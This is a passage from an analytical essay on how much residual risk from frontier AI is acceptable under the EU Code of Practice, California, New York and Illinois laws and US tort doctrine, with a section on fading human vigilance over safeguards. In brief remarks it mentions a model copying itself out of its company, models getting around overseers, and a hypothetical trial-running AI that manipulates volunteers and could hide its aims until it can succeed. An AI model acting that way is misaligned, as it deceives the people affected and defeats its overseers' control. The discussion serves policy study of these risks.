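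The easiest way to show compliance is to sign the EU's Code of Practice and follow its Safety and Security chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have agreed to do. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain any gaps.

The Code covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include a version with few safeguards, and the Code recommends at least 20 working days for testing before release. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", which is a small comparative standard within the Code. Their security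 must protect against theft by insiders and by outsiders other than states. Insiders include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

The Code also requires each signatory to describe and justify how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by dividing capabilities into measurable tiers. The signatory must allow a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, a condition that the three state laws do not place on deployment. However, each signatory chooses its own criteria, and the Code sets no probability that they must meet.

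Unlike the American states, the EU also has an authority, the Commission, that can act against the model itself. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

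| Law | Who has the main duties | Before deployment | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | Maximum fine | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue | Publish a framework, and a risk summary by release | The developer | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, and file a disclosure statement | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
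| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York | The developer, with an auditor checking compliance each year | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Providers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the Code, also judge them acceptable | The developer first, subject to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

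The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer could ignore it without breaking the law.

### Two developers, a hundredfold apart

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical large developers in California. Alder's framework permits it to release a model only if the model adds no more than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people. Birch's framework permits 1 in 10,000. Each company publishes its framework, tests its model honestly, reports the results and releases a model exactly at its own limit.

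Alder and Birch have both complied with SB 53. Alder's model adds 0.01 expected deaths a year and Birch's adds one, so Birch's model is as dangerous as the one in the invented deployment. Under the legal-compliance standard, both risks are acceptable.

Suppose Alder's next model carries a risk of 1 in 500,000, which is twice Alder's limit but only a fiftieth of the risk from Birch's model. If Alder releases it, Alder has broken the law and Birch has not. Alder can avoid the breach by loosening its framework before the release and publishing the new text with a justification within 30 days of the change. If the attorney general thought the justification was weak, she would have to find some other breach, because the Act requires the company to give a reason but sets no standard for how good it must be.

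These laws therefore penalize a developer for breaking its commitments or hiding information, but not for the size of the risk it creates. They also give companies a reason to commit to less, because the attorney general can enforce each strict commitment in a framework.

The legal-compliance standard is nearly circular under laws like these. If a developer's main obligation is to follow a framework it wrote itself, the remaining risk counts as acceptable once the developer has done what it decided to do. The standard is no help to a company that sincerely wants to know where to set its limit, because any limit it chose would satisfy the standard.

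The frameworks in the example are more precise than real ones because they include numbers. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated both a severity and a probability, and none of the four laws requires them to. The memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. The frameworks often did not explain why the company had chosen its thresholds, or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. The memo recommends that future standards include explicit procedures for residual risk and clarify whether and how a company weighs that risk against the benefits of deployment. Until they do, two real companies could easily differ as much as Alder and Birch without anyone, including the companies themselves, being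 able to tell.

One might defend the standard as democratic, because California's legislators passed the law knowing that developers would choose their own thresholds. Legislatures often delegate technical questions. The German parliament did so for nuclear power, but it gave the decision to a public authority and set a strict standard for it to apply. California left the choice to the companies that profit from it and gave them no comparable instruction.

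The legislators do not seem to have thought they were settling the matter either. SB 53's findings state an intention to increase transparency, and add that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's law has nearly the same sentence about due care, which would be out of place in a law meant to define how much care is enough.

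### Raising standards without a number

Supporters of these laws can answer that a numerical limit would have achieved little, since nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model well enough to enforce one. They can add that a law may reduce risk by making a company's choices visible. Once Birch has to publish its framework, journalists, customers and its own staff can see that its limit is a hundred times looser than Alder's. If Birch relaxes the limit further, it must publicly explain why. Whistleblower protection makes it riskier for a company to depart from its published framework, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois will check whether the company follows it.

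The state laws also leave room for a common level of risk to emerge later. Each requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If a credible standards body agreed on a limit, Birch would have to explain publicly how it had dealt with that limit. California's Department of Technology must also review the main definitions in the state's law every year from January 2027 and recommend changes.

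In the EU, Birch would have to justify its criteria, show that it had left a safety margin and have outside evaluators test the model. If it could not convince the Commission, it might have to add safeguards or withdraw the model. Alder and Birch would probably not stay a hundredfold apart for long if the Commission compared their justifications and challenged the weaker one. How far the gap would narrow depends on how willing the Commission is to challenge a company's criteria, and its powers date only from August 2026.

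This is a persuasive case for having the laws. Disclosure alone is the weakest part of it, because most of the people a model endangers are not customers who can switch to another company, and because companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security. Audits and the power to withdraw a model are stronger parts.

But the argument counts against the legal-compliance standard. Publicity works only if people conclude that a company that has obeyed the law is still taking too much risk, and the standard implies that they would be mistaken. Anyone who hopes that public criticism will push Birch towards Alder's limit already believes that a compliant developer can impose an unacceptable risk.

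### Manipulation drops out and comes back

Some evidence suggests that these laws have already changed which risks companies cover. In The Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He uses the term "safety differential" for the difference between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

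His main example is persuasion. In its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI treated persuasion as seriously as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and gave it its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped it from the second version, in April 2025, on the grounds that it did not fit a framework for preventing harms such as thousands of deaths. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. These responses were real, but OpenAI published no thresholds or commitments for them.

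In May 2026 OpenAI brought back much of the subject, now called harmful manipulation, in its new Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote in response to California's SB 53 and the EU's law. The EU Code is probably the main reason, since it lists manipulation by name, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. Maynard sees little sign that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime.

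He finds the same pattern more widely. Sudden harms that are easy to quantify appear in all kinds of documents, but manipulation is missing from most of the companies' voluntary frameworks, even though they discuss it fluently where the law requires them to. He suggests that a risk tends to stay in a voluntary framework if it is measurable, severe enough and auditable, and if managing it does not put the company at too much of a disadvantage to its competitors. The last condition is the most troubling because it has nothing to do with how much harm the risk could cause.

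Maynard relies on public documents, which show what companies have committed to but not everything they do. His paper is a preprint, and he rewrote it from a version he produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies. However, the history of OpenAI's persuasion category is on the public record, and it is hard to explain without the new laws.

The episode partly supports the laws' defenders, because regulators got OpenAI to take public responsibility for a risk it had decided to leave out. But OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks, and nothing in the episode indicates that the law changed how much of any risk the company will accept.

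### Models and harms outside the definitions

Even a perfect framework would cover only the models, uses and harms that the law defines. Under the legal-compliance standard, anything outside those definitions is acceptable unless some other law applies.

SB 53 only partly covers internal deployment. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so in-house use alone does not require a company to publish a transparency report. The company's framework must still describe how the company manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house. Roughly every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

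However, California's Act does not define "extensively", and it exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. A company could use its most capable model in-house for a year without publishing anything about it. New York's original bill would have counted most in-house use as deployment and so subjected it to the ban on unreasonable risk, but the amended law adopted California's definition. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept a model for its own research might therefore argue that the EU Act did not apply to it.

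Smaller developers have much lighter duties. A company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but earns less than $500 million a year does not need a framework. Its transparency report must include basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of catastrophic risk. The company must also report critical incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But in all three state laws the main fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company can break these rules without facing them.

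Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would count as small, however capable its model was. New York's original bill instead covered any company that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amended version uses revenue and the computing power used in training, so a distilled copy of a dangerous model could fall outside it. The EU's lower threshold for computing power covers more of these models.

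In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. This is a reasonable way to legislate for a new technology, but it leaves open for now how the law should treat those risks.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some very large harms because it counts each incident separately. A model could contribute to 200 incidents, each killing 40 people and doing little other damage, and none of the 8,000 deaths would count. Developers must report some smaller accidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, but their frameworks do not have to address the danger beforehand.

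The three state laws cover cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the risk would seem to fall outside all three. The EU Code covers offensive hacking more broadly.

The state laws have a better-designed exclusion for risk from information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a comparative standard with books and the internet as its baseline. A developer cannot exclude a danger on the grounds that a rival's model already gives the same help, so the exclusion does not grow as more models come on the market.

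People harmed by a model cannot use these state laws to obtain compensation. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right to sue over a violation. But all three laws leave developers' other legal duties in force, including the general duty of care.

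## Whether the duty of care fills the gaps that statutes leave

The duty of care applies to every developer, whatever its revenue, and to harms that the frontier AI statutes do not mention. A defender of the legal-compliance standard can therefore argue that Birch, the hypothetical developer with the looser limit, complies with the law only if it takes reasonable care as well as following its own framework. If its limit was careless, Birch has not complied, and the risk is not acceptable under the standard.

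The standard is much more plausible if it counts the duty of care as well as statutes. Whether it works depends on how courts decide what care is reasonable, and on whether a developer can find out what they would require before it deploys a system.

### What a victim has to prove

The rules vary between American states, but someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove four things:

1. The developer owed the victim a duty of care. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract.
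2. The developer breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care.
3. The breach caused the harm, meaning that the victim would probably have escaped it if the developer had been careful.
4. The victim suffered actual damage, such as an injury or the loss of property.

Because of the fourth requirement, nobody can sue a developer whose reckless release happens to harm no one. Defenders of the legal-compliance standard should therefore say that a developer fails in its legal obligations as soon as it is careless, even if no victim has a claim yet. Otherwise, a strict reader might conclude that a careless release breaks no law until someone is hurt, which would make the standard absurd.

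### The sunken barge

The best-known test for breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal about a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men from a tug had carelessly adjusted the barge's mooring lines, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the lines gave way.

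Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

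In the invented deployment, the further safeguard costs $40 million a year (*B*) and lowers the risk by 1 in 20,000 (*P*). The value of preventing 10,000 deaths is $130 billion (*L*). *P* × *L* is $6.5 million, which is less than *B*, so the developer may leave the safeguard out. But if a careful developer would have foreseen a risk of 1 in 1,000, which the safeguard would halve, *P* × *L* rises to $65 million and leaving the safeguard out is negligent.

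This is cost-benefit analysis again, without the extra weight that ALARP gives to safety. The burden of proof is also less favourable to safety. In *Edwards*, the mine owner had to show that a precaution cost too much, whereas an American victim has to show that the developer should have taken a precaution. But juries seldom do this arithmetic. They decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and they might hold a company that could have prevented 10,000 deaths to a higher standard than the formula sets.

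### Tugs without radios

Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, had already refused to treat common practice as a complete defence, so a developer may not be able to avoid the calculation by doing what its competitors do. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather warnings that should have led them to seek shelter.

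Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers. Any sets on other companies' tugs belonged to the crews. Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that a reliable receiver was cheap. The Second Circuit held that courts ultimately decide what care is required.

Common practice is still evidence of what reasonable care requires, and courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as a strong sign of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards can acquire legal force in this way. But a developer that matches its competitors may still be careless if the whole industry takes too little care. That is a real possibility for frontier AI, since Stelling and colleagues found companies neglecting risk management methods that others in the industry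 already used.

A defendant who obeys a statute can still be negligent, for example by driving a lorry at the speed limit in thick fog. Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a defendant can offer compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have done more. Under section 14, a defendant who breaks a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people in the victim's position.

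### Judging the risk in order to comply

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants to know, before release, whether it has met all its legal obligations. It can work through the statutes with a checklist, but for the duty of care it must judge whether the saving from leaving out the $40 million safeguard is worth the danger. The developer was supposed to get that judgment from the legal-compliance standard. The entry "all met" in the description of the deployment therefore already depended on an answer to this question.

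There are few if any precedents on general-purpose frontier models, which weakens one argument for the standard. Its defenders can reply that the developer only has to predict what a court would decide, as companies do in every area of law, and doesn't have to judge the risk itself. This would be a good reply if there were enough precedents, but even many precedents may not yield a rule. Hand reviewed more than a dozen earlier decisions about absent barge attendants and found no general rule in them.

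More importantly, the jury whose decision is being predicted needs some way to decide what care was reasonable. It can't look to the law for the answer, because the law leaves that question to the jury. Somebody has to weigh the danger against the burden of reducing it, or use some other standard of acceptable risk. Adding the duty of care therefore keeps the legal-compliance standard from approving whatever a company writes in its framework, but only by relying on one of the competing standards.

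The duty of care fills only part of the gap. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that after a car accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to treat AI similarly, examining a developer's tests and safeguards but not its decision to deploy a poorly understood model. A developer could then take every reasonable precaution and still impose a risk that no court had weighed against the model's benefits.

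Weil probably understates the reach of negligence when he says that developers are liable only for omitting well-established precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held a tug owner liable for cargo lost in 1928 because its tugs lacked working radio receivers, even though these were not yet well established on tugs. But the cargo owners could point to a cheap device that would have helped, which a victim of an AI system cannot do if nobody yet knows how to make the model safe.

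### Certificates as proof of care

Some reformers want to give developers an answer before they deploy. A developer would obtain a certificate from an approved body, and the certificate would protect it in court, as in Ball's private governance proposal. California's SB 813 took this form early in its passage, but legislators weakened the protection as they amended it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions:

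| Version of SB 813 | What the developer gains if a victim sues |
|---|---|
| Early version | Certification is an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim |
| Later amendment | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| Final text, signed 9 September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The presumption would have changed less than it seems, because a victim already has to prove that the developer was careless. It might mainly have led judges to dismiss weak cases early. The final text gives an audit roughly the weight that American courts already give to obeying a statute. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but interprets it as allowing courts to treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit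 could also hurt the defense of a developer that ignored a weakness the auditor found.

The Act requires a state agency to set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. It does not require developers to be audited, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable. Governor Newsom has ordered the agency to publish the criteria by May 2027 and has asked for advice on stronger measures, such as placing these auditors inside frontier AI companies.

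California nearly asked auditors to judge whether a risk was acceptable. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's June 2026 version, describes standards that would have covered whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. The final text omits that test, and the audits it defines examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

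The argument for giving compliant companies stronger legal protection is that they gain little from paying for a demanding audit if a jury can disregard the result. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may make compliance a full defence, but urge caution because standards can fall behind the technology and industry can gain too much influence over the bodies that set them. A full defence might also protect a developer that discovered a serious flaw after it received its certificate.

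A legislature that wants certainty has to state clearly how its rules affect lawsuits. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, reports that many scholars consider the existing doctrines on this question muddled. But even a statute that clearly protected certified developers from liability would only move the decision about acceptable risk from the jury to the certifier, who would still need a standard for making it.

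### Liability without fault

Weil argues that courts should hold developers of frontier AI strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were, because developing it can be very dangerous even when done carefully. Strict liability already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, and it covers the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous.

At the central estimate, the hypothetical deployment leaves an expected loss of $13 million a year without the further safeguard. Under negligence, the public bears that loss, because leaving the safeguard out was reasonable. Strict liability would shift the loss to the developer. The developer still wouldn't buy the safeguard, because it costs more than it saves in expected damages, but it would have a reason to look for a cheaper one, to use what it privately knows about its model, and to withhold a model whose expected damages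 exceeded its profits.

American courts may not take this step on their own. They rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, van der Merwe and colleagues report, and typically don't apply strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, therefore asks legislatures to act. It would make developers strictly liable if a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations causes any of the following:

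- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury to at least 500 people
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill counts total harm over any 12 months as well as harm from single events, so it would cover the 200 incidents with 40 deaths each that fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. A company that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from modified versions. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt. Victims could still sue for negligence over smaller harms.

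Critics often object that strict liability would discourage useful models. Weil replies that this would happen only when expected damages approached the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This reply depends on the developer and its paying customers receiving most of the benefits. If a model mainly speeds up research that anyone can use, its developer might pay for all of the harm and earn little from the benefits. This would hardly matter in the invented example, where the developer could cover the expected damages with less than 1% of the model's $2 billion benefit, or 6.5% at the top of the range.

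Strict liability avoids the circularity because a court no longer has to decide what care was reasonable. But it does not make the residual risk acceptable, because being able to pay compensation for deaths does not entitle a company to risk causing them.

### Losses larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the hypothetical developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance. The event in the example would cost $130 billion, but the developer can lose only $20 billion, and the difference reduces what the further safeguard is worth to it:

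| Yearly risk before the safeguard | Damages the safeguard saves, if the developer could pay in full | Damages it saves if the developer can pay only $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $650,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $6.5 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $65 million | $10 million |

At the highest risk, the safeguard costs $40 million and is worth more than that to society, but it is worth only $10 million to the developer. Once the harm exceeds $20 billion, the developer also has no financial reason to care whether the event kills 10,000 people or a million.

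Compulsory insurance would increase the money available for compensation, and an insurer could charge careless developers more. But no insurer can promise unlimited cover. Weil notes that regulators would have to estimate the greatest harm a model was likely to cause before setting the required cover, and insurers would need similar evaluations to set premiums. Both would face the same measurement problem as a regulator trying to enforce a fixed limit on risk.

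The United States dealt with uninsurable nuclear accidents through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps operators' liability. Kierans and colleagues think the promise of a cap could persuade AI companies to accept rigorous safety standards. Weil objects that a cap helps guarantee compensation but does little to prevent disasters. His argument is stronger for now, because a cap would weaken developers' incentive to prevent accidents, and nobody can yet write rules that would make up for this in frontier AI, as regulators can for nuclear reactors.

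Causation is another obstacle, particularly for safeguards that only sometimes work. A victim who sues for negligence normally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The $40 million safeguard would prevent half of these events, so the chance that it would have prevented any particular one is only 50%, and the victim's claim fails. A developer that should have foreseen a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be negligent to leave the safeguard out, but it might never have to pay damages.

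Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a safeguard would have worked, but they would still have to connect the harm to the model. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. The hypothetical developer could also argue that four in five of these attacks would have happened anyway with a rival's model. A court might reject that argument, but the outcome is hard to predict.

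Misuse by other people makes the outcome even harder to predict. Courts tend to excuse a defendant if the criminal's act was unforeseeable, but AI companies have publicly warned about such misuse, so it would be difficult for them to call it unforeseeable. Kierans and colleagues add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by outsiders if their own security was inadequate. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, and Congress protected them by statute in 2005. States could easily reach different conclusions about AI.

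A lawsuit can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe might still destroy the courts or leave the company unable to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that if they had to choose between regulation and tort law for governing frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation.

### Charging for near misses

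Weil proposes using punitive damages to address the problem of uninsurable losses. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to charge the developer for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial gets too few volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The direct harm is limited, but the episode shows that the system is willing to deceive people against its developer's wishes, and a more capable system of that kind might wait for a chance to do something far worse.

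The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are *k* near misses for every catastrophe with a loss of *L*, the charge for each one has to be

$$\frac{L}{k}$$

For the invented deployment, with a loss of $130 billion and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Average time between near misses | Charge for each near miss |
|---|---|---|
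| 1,000 | 10 years | $130 million |
| 100 | 100 years | $1.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,000 years | $13 billion |

With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the charges average $13 million a year, which equals the expected loss, and the developer could afford each one. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, it might have to pay $13 billion for a single minor accident. Weil acknowledges that his proposal would probably fail to prevent the most extreme risks if near misses were that rare. The proposal could not cover extinction even with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, because eight billion deaths at $13 million each, divided by 1,000, comes to $104 trillion per near miss.

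Courts would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done. Weil wants researchers to develop methods for this, but for now a jury would have to choose between experts whose estimates might differ by a factor of 100. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be lawful. If the near miss did $5 million of harm, punitive damages of $130 million would be 26 times the compensation.

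The near misses that reach court may also involve only models that deceive clumsily enough to be caught. Weil's own account of the danger implies that a model that conceals its aims until it can succeed would produce no warning. Large charges would give developers a reason to prevent near misses, but also to settle them quietly before anyone recognised what they were. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring a regulator to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. That regulator would have to decide in advance how much risk to accept.

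## How vigilance fades in well-run organisations

A medicine's chemistry stays the same after approval, but a regulator that approved a frontier model would also be relying on the people who operate its safeguards to read the alerts, look into odd results and turn down requests for exceptions. The other standards rely on those people too, because a cost-benefit analysis, a fixed limit, a comparison with rivals and a safety case all use an estimate of how well the safeguards worked when they were assessed. If the staff later become less attentive, the residual risk rises, even though the model, the law and the written procedures haven't changed.

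### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched the screen. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers watched a simulated radar display for two hours and reported occasional signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Many later experiments found a similar decline.

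Mackworth could reduce or prevent the decline by interrupting the watch with a telephone call or a half-hour break, or by telling people how well they were doing. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, notes that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This is a problem for any safety policy that consists largely of reminders.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

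Experts doing their normal jobs show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all cases in that period were positive, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half were positive, and missed 12% of the same cancers. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, but one would expect this to make them less careful, since no patient's treatment depended on the result.

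This finding suggests that developers could overestimate their safeguards. Suppose a developer tests the employees who review suspicious conversations by giving them a batch in which half are real attacks. If they behave like the radiologists, they will miss 12% of attacks in the test and 30% in normal operation. Even though nobody has cheated, the safeguard will let through two and a half times as many attacks as the developer expects.

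Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. They found that people can still tell a target from a non-target, but want more evidence before they report one. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Telling people after every item whether they had been right made the problem worse, probably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. The average effect may be overestimated, because small studies reported the most extreme results, which can be a sign that journals favoured striking findings.

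Some of the misses may come from answering too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their answers, which is a good argument for letting reviewers reopen a case. Habitually pressing the same key too quickly seems less likely to explain the radiologists' misses, because they had to interpret four or more images per patient.

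Real attempts at catastrophic misuse may be much rarer than anything in these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Machines that are usually right

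Organisations can hand monitoring to software, which doesn't get bored, but people still have to notice when the software fails, and they check it less if it nearly always works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between good and poor.

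Psychologists use the term "complacency" for this reduced checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice doesn't eliminate it. People can also show a related automation bias, following a machine's wrong advice or missing problems it failed to flag. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

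A better monitor can still be safer even if its human checkers become less vigilant. Suppose that one monitor misses 1 attack in 20, and its checkers, who often see it fail, catch four-fifths of those misses, so 1 attack in 100 gets through. A better monitor misses only 1 in 100, but its checkers have relaxed and catch a third of those misses, so 1 in 150 gets through. An assessor who assumed that the checkers would stay as vigilant as before would have expected 1 in 500.

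### Drift towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that competitive organisations tend to worsen individual lapses rather than correct them. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes an organisation's work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push the work away from economic failure by cutting costs, and staff push it away from an unacceptable workload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, while safety campaigns push it back. The safety boundary is hard to see until somebody has crossed it.

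Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, loading, schedule and crew had each made choices that seemed sensible in their own department, but none of them could see the combined effect. He argues that this disaster, like those at Bhopal and Chernobyl, resulted from a steady migration towards danger under pressure to save money, rather than from a coincidence of independent errors. Having several safeguards can hide the migration, because a shortcut past one of them has no visible effect while the others hold.

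He also doubts that anyone follows rules exactly. Instructions usually cover one task at a time, whereas workers do several at once, and civil servants can stage a strike by "working according to rules". An investigator can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, but workers were probably breaking the same rule on days without one.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. The result helps check that his theory is internally consistent, but the modellers built the simulation from his assumptions, so it is not much evidence about real companies.

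Drift can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven, because she wanted a case of an organisation that had violated its rules. She found that the actions she had taken for violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers had known for years that hot gas could damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. After each flight they examined the damage, made a repair and formally accepted the remaining risk. NASA came to see the problem as acceptable because the shuttle kept coming back, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

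Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. At each review, NASA compared the new damage with what it had accepted last time, so the standard moved a little with every flight. A developer that compares each model only with its previous one can lower its standard in the same way. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). After years of success, the people who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe. The engineers lacked the data to do that, so their managers overruled them and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

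The psychologist James Reason explains in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) why organisations learn so little from success. Managers get constant, clear figures about output, but the only sign of good protection is that accidents don't happen. After several years without an accident, the protection seems excessive, and managers are tempted to trade some of it for production.

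### What three safeguards are worth

Suppose a developer relies on three layers of safeguards, that each fails to stop 1 attack in 100, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

If the failure rate of each of three independent layers rises tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the chance that all three fail together rises a thousandfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

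The failures may also have a common cause. Let *p* be the failure rate of one safeguard and *β* the share of its failures that disable all three. The chance that all three fail is then roughly

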